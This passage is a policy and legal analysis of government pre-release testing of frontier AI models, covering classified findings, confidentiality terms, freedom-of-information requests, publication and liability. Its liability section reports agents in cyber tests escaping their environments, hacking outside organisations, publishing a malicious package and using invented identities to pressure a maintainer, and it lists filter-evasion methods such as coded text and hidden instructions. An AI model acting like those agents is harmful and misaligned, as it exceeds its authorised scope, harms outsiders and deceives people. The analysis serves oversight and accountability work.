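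Most of AISI's work probably falls in the bottom row, OFFICIAL, which is a classification in Britain. An American who receives an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE report may mistake it for an unclassified document and handle it too loosely, so AISI should write the handling rules on the report.

### What a foreign tester needs before it can see American secrets

1. A security agreement between the two states, in which each promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own. Britain has had one with the United States since 1961, and the EU since 2007. The memoranda between AI institutes are no substitute.
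2. A disclosure decision. The security agreement makes sharing possible but does not oblige anyone to share. An American official still has to decide that this particular information may go to this particular government, and will ask what the United States gets in return. Material marked NOFORN may not go to any foreigner. It is much easier to write a set of questions for release to Britain from the start than to get the marking changed later, so AISI should ask before CAISI writes them.
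3. Cleared people. Britain vets its own staff, and the United States normally accepts the result. Vetting can take months, which is longer than any testing window, so AISI has to clear people before it knows which model they will test. Clearance may also not be enough for a French citizen on AISI's staff if the Americans have released the material only to British nationals.
4. Cleared premises and computers. A safe and a locked room will do for paper. To run a large model on secret questions, the tester needs a whole group of approved servers, and few institutes are likely to have one.
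5. The originator's consent to any further sharing. If AISI's report quotes or reveals an American secret, the United States controls that part of the report even though AISI wrote it. AISI cannot send it to Australia, or to the developer, without asking.

The same rules protect secrets that Britain shares with the United States. Under the 2009 order, American officials must presume that leaking information a foreign government gave them in confidence would damage national security.

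A tester that uses questions from several countries should keep the results for each country's questions in a separate file. Otherwise, one government's refusal can block the release of the whole report.

### When the developer's staff cannot read the findings

Suppose CAISI runs a classified test and finds that a model gives correct help with a step in making a weapon. Many of the developer's engineers who could fix this cannot legally read the report. Only American citizens can hold a full American clearance. An agency can give a foreign specialist limited access for one project, but only to information it could release to that person's country, and only if investigators can look into the person's past ten years. Developers employ many foreign nationals, including some Anthropic staff who were cut off by the June export order.

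Testers usually write two reports on a classified test: a secret one containing the questions and answers, and another that gives the engineers only what they need to do their work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, did something similar with Anthropic in 2025. It tested Claude on classified systems, then gave the company an unclassified list of warning signs to look for in conversations. Anthropic's engineers used the list and invented examples to build a filter.

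The engineers then have to send the repaired model back to find out whether the repair worked. If the first test produced 30 dangerous answers and the new filter stops 27 of them, they learn that it caught 90%. With so few cases, the true rate for questions of this kind could be from about 73% to 98%. The engineers would most want to know whether the three remaining failures have something in common, but they can't tell from the score. They can guess and try again, but every round takes time, and the government may limit the number of rounds because each score reveals a little about the questions.

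A few cleared engineers inside the company can shorten this, since they can read the three failures and choose the repair. But they cannot explain the choice to their colleagues, who may later undo the repair without knowing why it was made. A foreign tester is in a worse position if its own classified report has to reach an American company. Britain would have to ask the American government to vouch for the people and premises receiving the report, and in practice Washington would probably learn of the finding before the developer.

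### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The clearest example so far involves encryption, which protects data with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time without the key. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

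Reporters have described a pause in research that the statement does not mention. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October and Google since November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

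The NSA is also considering stricter rules, according to the Reuters story. People in the AI industry would need American clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. One source said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

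The 2009 order should make it difficult for the government to classify these discoveries against a company's will, because the companies made them in their own laboratories. The government can classify its own analysis of what they reported, but receiving a report probably does not give it control over the original. The order also protects basic science that has no clear connection to national security, though code-breaking would hardly qualify. The simplest route for the NSA is a contract in which a company agrees to give it control of the work. Companies may well agree. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

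Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had found the weaknesses to the NSA. His response was typical of originator control, although he did not cite the rule. Nobody has said whether AISI also knew.

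### What AISI could have found, and whom it would have told

AISI might have found the same weaknesses if it had been testing the same models, but it may not have had access to them. Neither company has named the models, and Stan reported that for part of the autumn the White House wanted new models kept from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

Even with access, AISI would probably have missed the weaknesses. Its published cyber tests mostly measure whether a model can break into a simulated network, where a computer can check the result. New mathematics has no known answer to check against. AISI would have needed cryptographers to pick promising problems and check pages of argument, as well as far more computing than a few weeks on a limited account allows. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which includes the NCSC, employs cryptographers who could do this work.

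A more realistic aim would have been an early warning. Testers can give a model weakened versions of real encryption, with short keys or fewer rounds of scrambling, and record how far it gets. A computer can check each success, and AISI would know to call in the experts if results improved suddenly from one model to the next. The test may now need special permission, because Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. A foreign tester should check that these safeguards are switched off in its reduced-safeguard version.

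Had AISI found a real weakness, its obligations would have depended on how it ran the test.

- With its own questions on an account that the developer could not read, the finding would have been British. AISI would have told the NCSC, and GCHQ has a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. No published agreement would have required Britain to tell Washington, though GCHQ would almost certainly have told the NSA. Britain would then have controlled further sharing of its own report.
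- If the developer was logging the account, it could have read the same answers and told the NSA first. Under the proposed first-look rule, it might have had no choice.
- In a joint test with American classified questions, AISI might have needed American consent to tell anyone else, including the developer.

AISI's duty to the developer is less clear. An encryption weakness that a model finds is not a flaw in the model, so an access agreement that requires the tester to report "vulnerabilities in the model" would not clearly cover it. The agreement should state whom the tester tells first when a model discovers something dangerous about the outside world, and should leave the tester free to warn its own government at once.

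### What secrecy costs and what it protects

The case for keeping a finding secret depends on how long the problem takes to fix. A software maker can often fix a flaw within days, after which there is little reason to hide it. A recipe for a biological weapon has no comparable fix, so a government has good reason to keep the details secret indefinitely, even after the developer has fixed the model. A flaw in encryption is an intermediate case, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years.

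During those years, a published method would help attackers. It would also expose old messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and new encryption cannot protect those copies. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. These are strong reasons to keep the method secret, but weaker reasons to hide which systems are at risk.

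The American agencies hid both, which caused confusion. They announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes guidance in which the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods without stating that any of them was broken. It was also unclear, until Whitehouse clarified it the next day, whether the warning referred to a paper Anthropic had published two days earlier on a different kind of cryptography. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value. Google and Mozilla did speed up their move to newer encryption, so the vague warning had some of its intended effect.

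People who have to act on the warning cannot tell how urgent it is. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by the middle of 2027. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems. An AI company is an unusually attractive target and can replace its systems more easily than a hospital can, so both dates may be sensible, but a hospital's head of IT has no way to check.

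The secret may not last until 2030 in any case. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others with similar models could too. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, expects foreign companies to continue the research that American ones have stopped. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Those estimates concern general ability, so they are a poor guide to when a Chinese company might find these particular weaknesses, but they make it risky to count on years of secrecy.

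Secrecy also hides what the home government has done to a model. VandeHei reports, without naming his sources, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after reviews that the NSA keeps secret. If so, AISI could receive a model that American officials had already sent back, without knowing what was wrong with the earlier version. AISI should ask the developer, and record in its report if the developer says it is not free to answer.

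The best use of foreign testers with security clearances may be to check secret findings without publishing them. Whitehouse called the cryptographic discovery valid, but did not say whether British mathematicians had confirmed it or had relied on the NSA's assurance. If the NSA gave GCHQ the method, a British team could repeat the work, and the two governments could publish the names of the affected algorithms and a shared estimate of the time left to replace them. They should also set a date, perhaps six months ahead, to reconsider whether the method still needs to be secret.

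## Protecting the tester's questions and the developer's secrets

The rules on state secrets don't protect most of what a tester and a developer want to hide from each other, because it isn't classified. A developer that hosts the model can read the government's questions as they arrive, and a government that tests the model learns things the developer's rivals would find valuable. Each side can promise discretion, but the developer also has to watch for theft and misuse, which is hard if it has promised not to read what happens on the tester's account.

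### What leaks in each direction

A set of questions reveals more than any single question. If a tester asks forty questions about one step in growing a virus and two about the next, the developer can guess which step the government considers the bottleneck. Follow-up questions show which answers the tester thought were wrong.

Questions can also reach the next model's training data without anyone meaning to cheat. The server keeps a copy of every prompt, and months later an engineer collects old prompts to train a new model to handle difficult requests. The engineer strips out the customers' names, which removes the only sign that some prompts came from a test. The tester then cannot tell whether the new model is more capable or was trained on the questions.

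Safeguard tests have a similar problem. The tester wants the developer to learn from the attacks that worked, but if the developer trains its filter on all of them, it will pass a repeat of the test even if slight variations of those attacks still get past the filter. The tester should hand over some attacks of each kind and keep the rest for the retest.

A tester can check for leaked questions by randomly splitting a new set in half and using only one half at first. Suppose a later model answers 70 of the 100 used questions correctly but only 50 of the 100 unused ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 33 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the scores are 60 and 50, the interval runs from about −4 to 24, so the result is inconclusive. The tester would need almost 400 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point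 gap.

The developer's secrets include the model's existence, its launch date and any weaknesses the test finds. A tester with deep access may also see the model's raw reasoning and the design of its filters. In Britain, AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). European evaluators may learn more, because the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give them training data and past test results where appropriate, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

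Researchers often move between governments and AI companies, and they take what they know with them. Inside knowledge can also be worth money on the stock market. When two of the leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, an official who knew that an unreleased model had failed a test could have profited from that knowledge.

### Technical protections for a hosted test

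A separate endpoint, with a network address and servers that only the tester uses, is a good start. The developer can switch off logging there without affecting other customers. It can also keep the model unchanged during a test, which ordinary services often fail to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes providers that replace an overloaded model with a compressed or weaker one without telling anyone, and mid-test updates that make earlier results useless. But everything sent to a separate endpoint is obviously a test, so a dishonest developer could put a better-behaved model there. The developer's security staff also have no ordinary traffic on the endpoint to compare with the tester's.

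Named accounts help the developer notice suspicious logins, such as a tester's password being used at 3 a.m. from the wrong country. But they also reveal which virologist is working on which model. AISI could instead identify testers to the developer by number and keep the list of names itself, to be opened if something goes wrong. The developer might reasonably refuse this for a version without safeguards, where it wants to know exactly who is using the model, and export rules may require names in any case.

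The terms on logging need the most careful drafting, because "we won't log your prompts" can mean several things. A developer could promise not to train on prompts but still let staff read them, or promise that no person will read them but still keep copies on a disk, where a thief could find them. Even if the developer stores no prompts, its filters may scan each one and record the result. Copies also collect in crash reports, temporary caches and backups, which people often don't think of as logs.

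Some developers already offer business customers "zero data retention", under which they normally delete prompts once the model has answered. This is safer than a promise to delete them after 30 days, because a court can order the developer to keep them before the 30 days are up. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention.

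The developer can still watch for theft without reading prompts, by recording the time, origin and size of each request. A sudden jump in volume may mean that someone is copying the model through its answers. But a thorough cyber test also produces enormous volumes, so the tester should send the developer a weekly forecast of its request volume. Misuse is harder to spot, because nearly every request on an account for testing weapons knowledge looks like misuse, and a filter that flags them all is useless. A filter that looks for requests outside the agreed subjects would work better. It can scan prompts in memory and store only the alarms.

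Someone still has to keep a full record. After agents in AISI's cyber tests took actions against real people in 2026, investigators needed to reconstruct what had happened. The tester is the natural choice, since it can store the transcripts on its own machines and give the developer the relevant part after an incident. Alternatively, the developer can store an encrypted log while the tester holds the key. Encryption prevents an engineer from later training on the log by accident, but it does not stop a developer that is willing to break its word, because the developer's server handles the plain text first.

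Testers can hide much of a test from the developer by running their own software around the model. AISI's testing program, Inspect, can send the model one step of a task at a time while the answer key, the scoring and the other steps stay in London. The developer sees the prompts but not whether the model passed. The developer also can't see what tools an agent is using on the tester's side, so it may want a description of them and a way to stop the run.

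Testers can undo this protection when they grade the answers. If they grade with a second model that another company hosts, that company receives the questions, the answers and the marking guide. A government should grade sensitive tests with a model on its own machines.

Encrypting the question set protects it in storage and on the way to the developer. Unless the test runs in an enclave, the developer can still see the questions during the test, because the model has to read them in plain text. Some test writers add a unique string of characters to their files so that developers can find and remove them from training data. The string belongs in the stored files and not in the prompts, because the developer, and perhaps the model, would recognize from it that a question is part of a test.

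The most reliable protection is to keep questions private and use each one only once or twice, but the supply runs out quickly. A tester that writes 1,000 questions and shows 200 to each model has none left after five models, the number that Anthropic and OpenAI released in three weeks of September 2026. It makes sense to save unused questions for models that show a large jump in ability.

Testers inside a developer's offices have less control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests securing such visits with company-managed devices, escorts and activity logs, which could also reveal testers who stray outside the agreed review. But it warns that too much developer control over evaluators' notes can make their work less independent or less credible. A government tester should never put an answer key on a laptop that the developer manages. The developer could check notes for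 trade secrets before testers take them out of the building, without keeping a copy.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law

A confidentiality agreement for a test should bind both sides. Standard versions often protect only the company that supplies the product, so an agreement signed by an AISI official may cover the model but not AISI's test questions.

Trade-secret law favours the developer too. In Britain and the United States, a trade secret must have commercial or economic value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. A filter's design easily qualifies, but a government's question set may not, since the government does not sell it or compete with anyone. English law on breach of confidence doesn't require commercial value, but a government that relies on it usually has to show that disclosure would harm the public interest. The contract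 therefore matters more to the tester than to the developer.

If a developer breaks the contract by training on the test questions, a court can order it to stop using them but cannot easily remove them from the model. Making the developer pay for replacement questions and a new test would be a more useful remedy.

US federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, and face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The Act doesn't cover British officials, and Britain has no general equivalent. AISI should therefore expect that an American developer that tests with both CAISI and AISI may ask it for stricter contract terms.

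American institutes can also use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment and ideas, but the laboratory pays the partner no money. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets it receives from the partner. It can also withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint research, including those its own staff produced, for up to five years. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces one for work on private testing methods. NIST described its 2024 deals with developers as memoranda and those of May 2026 simply as agreements, so it is unclear whether any of them carries these protections.

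Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could ask to join a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) for a joint test. NIST would then have to consider whether Britain lets American organisations join similar research, but this should not be a serious obstacle.

The confidentiality terms that American agencies accept would be a useful model, but foreign governments can't read them. President Trump's June order, as printed in the Federal Register, makes federal access to the most advanced models subject to "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements and to protection against insiders and intellectual property theft. The details are in the unpublished framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that its secrecy would leave American allies guessing. A foreign tester can still ask the developer for the same terms, even if the developer may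 not show the tester what they are.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask an American or British public body for its records, which it must release unless an exemption applies. A test creates records in at least one government, or in two if the test is joint.

| Record | Likely American ground for refusal | Likely British ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's confidential documents | Exemption 4, commercial information | Section 41, information given in confidence; section 43, commercial interests |
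| The institute's own results | Exemption 5 for drafts and internal advice; CRADA protection, if there is one | Section 43, if release would harm the developer |
| Questions about weapons | Exemption 1, if classified | Section 24, national security |
| Reports from another government | Exemption 1, if classified | Section 27, international relations |

A developer has less protection against the release of results that the institute produced itself. Exemption 4 covers information that the American government obtained from someone else, so a score that CAISI's staff measured may fall outside it unless the score reveals something the company supplied. Section 41 has the same limit in Britain. It also generally doesn't cover a signed contract, because tribunals treat a contract as made by both sides rather than as information that one gave the other. Sections 24, 27 and 43 apply only if the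 public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release, so a finding that a popular product is dangerous could have to be released.

The best-known American freedom-of-information request concerns the rules for testing rather than a particular test. On 7 August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the unpublished framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework (Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026)). It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) stressed that the group sought nothing classified, and quoted a White House official who had implied in August that the framework was unclassified.

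On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record is the seven-page framework, and 28 others are messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" that may use a model early. The government called the names confidential because they came from the companies' customer lists. No court is known to have ruled on the refusal.

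The government relied partly on Exemption 1 for the framework, which covers only properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. American rules allow an agency to classify a document after someone requests it, if it does so one document at a time and under a senior official's direction, but nobody has said whether that happened here. Foreign testers should assume that a document they receive as unclassified could be classified later.

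British freedom of information requests have dealt more with the government's agreements with AI companies than with AI tests. In October 2025 the culture department refused a request for any agreements it held with Anthropic and nine other organisations, because checking for them would cost more than the £600 limit, or about three and a half days of one person's work. It suggested asking about two or three organisations instead (DCMS's *FOI2025/08916* (2025)). The consultancy Valliance asked a narrower question and learned that DSIT had run no trials under its memorandum with OpenAI (UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026)).

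In an April 2025 reply, DSIT confirmed that it held four ministers' official exchanges with AI chatbots but withheld them (DSIT, 2025). In another reply, it said it could extract the official ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then its secretary of state, if the request were narrower. The department therefore accepts that prompts and answers are records like any others, so AISI's test transcripts presumably are too. No public body is known to have released the transcripts of a pre-release test.

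A request for one named document, such as the access agreement with a single developer, is more likely to stay under the cost limit. It should now go to the Cabinet Office, which has taken over the AI Security Institute (AISI) from DSIT, according to the institute's GOV.UK page.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code that they obtain through their work, even without a contract with the developer. The duty also covers the outside experts whom the Commission appoints to test models. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must secure it properly and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

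Article 78 also protects inspections and audits, so the Commission could use it to keep its test questions secret from the public. It is less useful against the developer, because the developer is complying with the Act rather than applying it. To protect the questions from the developer, the Commission can make it switch off logging.

The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if a confidentiality arrangement with their country guarantees adequate protection. A memorandum on AI research would probably not be enough, so a British official who wants the AI Office's findings on an American model should check for such an arrangement first.

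### What the tester may do with what it learns

Developers usually supply a model so that a government can find the model's dangers. They may not expect the government to use the results for spying or to help a local company, and few public texts prohibit either use.

In Britain, a developer should assume that the intelligence services will hear of important findings. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre as part of the government's work on AI risks. The developer probably can't prevent this sharing by contract, because section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows anyone to give information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for their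 work without breaching a duty of confidence or any other restriction on disclosure.

The American position is similar in practice. NIST says the American institute's job includes working with the intelligence community on evaluations. A foreign government that helps with a joint test should expect American intelligence agencies to see its contribution.

The developer has a much better case for limiting how the account is used. Telling GCHQ that a model can break into a certain kind of network serves the purpose of AISI's test. But if GCHQ uses AISI's reduced-safeguard account to break into a network, the developer has supplied a weapon for free through access meant for a safety test, and the next developer will be less willing to give access.

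Allied institutes have shared results at least once. MeriTalk quotes Anthropic's announcement that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed the results to its American counterpart under their memorandum. Anthropic was presumably content with the sharing, since it announced it. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also includes sharing access to models, which the official summary of that memorandum does not, though this would still depend on the developer.

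Developers fear that testers will share their secrets with a domestic competitor, and testers can do more to calm this fear than any other. AISI works closely with Google DeepMind and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, but it also tests their rivals' models. The published British memoranda don't contain detailed rules for keeping the companies' secrets apart. AISI could use separate teams, but a small institute has only a few experts in each field and needs them on every test. It is more practical to separate what the developer told the tester from what the tester discovered. Under this rule, the design of a filter belongs to the developer, but AISI owns any attack it invented and should be free to warn other companies about it. If one company's secret documents helped AISI invent the attack, AISI should give that company time to fix its product before warning the others.

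A model may also find a flaw in somebody else's software during a test. If the developer has agreed not to read the answers, only the tester will know about the flaw. GCHQ's published process for such flaws starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, but officials can keep a flaw for intelligence work. The process excludes flaws received from a partner country that has already considered them. The American process has an exception for flaws covered by agreements with partners. A flaw that the two countries share could therefore escape a full review in one of them.

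Keeping such a flaw secret is riskier than usual because, once the developer releases the model, every customer can use it to search the same software, and some will find the flaw. The tester should tell the software's maker early enough to fix it before the model is released.

### Who publishes what

AISI's first results, published in May 2024, hid developers' names and called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow (Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024)). By 2026 it was publishing detailed cyber results for named models such as GPT-5.5. It still keeps much of its research private, and the minister said in January that AISI publishes "where possible" (Parallel Parliament).

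The safeguard tests of 2025 allow a comparison because both institutes and both developers published accounts of them. Whittaker summarises several of these side by side.

| Publisher | What it disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Why it did the work and what kinds of access helped | Most of the findings, which it left to the companies |
| CAISI | That its work led to security improvements | Most of the technical detail |
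| Anthropic | Kinds of attack that beat the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including coded text and hidden instructions | The number of weaknesses and the repair times |
| OpenAI | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, the attack's success rate and the one-day repair; more than a dozen reports on biological safeguards | Repair times for the biological safeguards |

The companies published more about their own weaknesses than the governments did. That is to their credit, but it also means the public learned what the companies chose to describe. Nobody has made clear who reviewed whose drafts.

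A system card, the safety report a developer issues with a model, usually describes outside tests in a few paragraphs written by the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives Google DeepMind as an example of a company that often mentions outside assessors without naming them, although its work with AISI on Gemini 3 was publicly known and a member of Parliament asked about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would have developers state how many questions they used and explain any change to an outside body's method. A foreign tester could require these disclosures before letting a developer cite its work.

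Developers have good reasons to see a draft before publication. They can spot a wrongly configured model, remove a trade secret that the tester did not recognise, and repair a flaw before criminals read about it. But they can also use the review to soften a conclusion or delay it until after launch. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the report, which METR said was not true of its other published reports. A legal team can claim to be looking for secrets, but it is hard to see why a communications team should have to approve a safety finding.

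Faster and freer publication is possible. In August 2026 the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published their analysis of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The analysis drew on about 1,300 transcripts and came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Protect Democracy's complaint cites the two reports as the kind of disclosure that lets others learn from a failure. But a past incident is easier to publish than a weakness in an unreleased product, so the example doesn't settle how soon a tester should publish such a weakness.

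The AI Security Institute (AISI) drafts its report, leaving gaps for the results, and gets the methods approved before it receives the model. This practice would help with any model, because a developer that comments on the draft can correct errors and point out secrets before anyone knows whether the findings will embarrass it.

### Model clauses in plain words

The time limits below are suggestions, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording to the law that governs the agreement.

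1. The developer will not store the tester's prompts or the model's answers, train any model on them or let any person read them. This covers caches, crash reports and backups, and the developer's suppliers.
2. The developer may record the time, origin and size of each request. It may run an automatic filter that keeps only alarms about requests outside the agreed subjects.
3. The tester will keep a complete record of the test for two years. After a serious incident or a justified alarm, it will give the developer the relevant part within 24 hours.
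4. If a court or another government orders the developer to keep or hand over the tester's data, the developer will tell the tester before it complies, unless the law forbids this.
5. If the developer trains a model on the test questions, even by accident, it will tell the tester which model, pay for replacement questions and provide access for a new test.
6. The tester will keep the developer's marked secrets confidential. The tester's own questions, methods and findings are not the developer's secrets.
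7. The tester will use the account only to test the model and its safeguards. No agency may use it for intelligence, police or military operations.
8. The tester may share findings with the national bodies and foreign institutes listed in an annex. It will not give the developer's secrets to a competitor, but it may warn other companies about an attack method 30 days after telling the developer.
9. If the model finds a flaw in other software, the tester will tell the software's maker within seven days. Only a minister may delay this, and the delay ends a week before the model's launch.
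10. If someone requests records of the test under a freedom-of-information law, the tester will give the developer five working days to comment. The tester decides what to release.
11. The developer has ten working days to comment on a draft report. It may ask the tester to remove secrets or dangerous detail, but it may not change or block a conclusion. The published report will state how many passages the tester removed at the developer's request.
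12. The developer may quote the tester's findings only with a link to the full public version, if there is one, and may not describe the test as an approval.
13. Nobody who works on the test may trade in the developer's shares, or a competitor's, until the findings are public or the model has been on sale for three months. Staff who leave for a competitor remain bound by clause 6.

A developer will probably resist clauses 1 and 11 most. If it refuses clause 1, the tester can still run the test with questions it is prepared to lose. Clause 11 is harder to give up, because a tester that lets the developer approve its conclusions can no longer call the report independent.

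## Who is liable when a test causes harm

In the summer of 2026, AISI and several AI developers discovered that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders. No court is known to have decided who must pay for the damage such attacks cause. A tester and a developer can agree beforehand how to divide the cost, but their agreement does not bind the victim, who may sue either.

### The accidents of 2026

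AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while the institute was comparing two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers tests of seven models on a hacking exercise. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A student in Texas had warned the maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

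AISI found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, though some had limited effects outside the test. Its security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Before it published its account on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and helped remove what the agent had left there.

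A claimant could cite several parts of AISI's account against it. AISI allowed internet access, switched off the cyber filters and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. But in other runs an agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly, which suggests that the problem also lay in the model.

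On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then found, in a search of 141,006 test runs, that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A contractor, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour.

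Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in an environment built by the same contractor. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that a Meta model also reached real systems because a test environment inadvertently gave it access. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during tests. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-statistics portal and opened non-public files. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported this three months later.

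Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it concluded instead that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet and had acted recklessly. The first explanation puts most of the blame on whoever set up the environment, while the second also implicates the company that trained the model. A court could hold both responsible. It might also ask why nobody intervened during runs that each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

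### What a tester could be sued or prosecuted for

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to get into a computer without permission, but only if the person intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. A more serious offence, which covers reckless damage, also requires that knowledge. Both can apply to someone in London who attacks a computer abroad. An AISI employee who started an approved exercise and did not know that the agent had gone outside it would probably not be guilty. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap here and asks whether it should be an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly.

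Staff who repeat a test with the same settings after seeing agents attack outsiders will struggle to argue that they did not expect it to happen again, and this defence weakens with each incident. British prosecutors generally cannot charge the Crown itself, so the criminal risk falls on individual staff and contractors.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Its main offences depend on intent, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company is liable when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Alston & Bird (2026) points out that such an agent may have no malicious aim and may be pursuing its task by methods outside its authorised scope. A victim can usually sue after losing at least $5,000, but not for the negligent design of software. This limit probably helps developers more than testers.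 The Act exempts the authorised work of American police and intelligence agencies but has no such exemption for foreign governments.

A website that an agent misuses may have a simpler claim, for breach of contract. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that this may be the most immediate legal risk in such cases. GitHub confirmed that the agent in AISI's test had violated its terms of service, but it would still have to show that AISI was a party to the contract, since the agent opened the accounts.

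Negligence requires no intent. The victim has to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the damage. Before July 2026, AISI could have argued that open internet access was common practice in such tests, but that argument is much harder to make now. However, English courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses, which make up much of the cost of a hack. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should instead be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm their agents cause even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

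Data protection law applies if the agent brings back personal information. AISI would then hold customer records that it had no reason to collect, and British law would govern how it handled them, wherever the customers live. It might have to notify the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, and the people affected could claim compensation, including for distress. AISI should keep the records at first, because investigators may need them, but block the test team's access to them and agree a deletion date with the victim.

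### Suing a government in another country's courts

A victim can usually sue a government in that government's own courts. In another country's courts, the government can claim state immunity, which blocks most claims over acts of state power. The main exception is for commercial activity. American and German courts decide whether an act is commercial by its nature rather than its purpose, so buying boots for an army counts as commercial because a private buyer could do the same.

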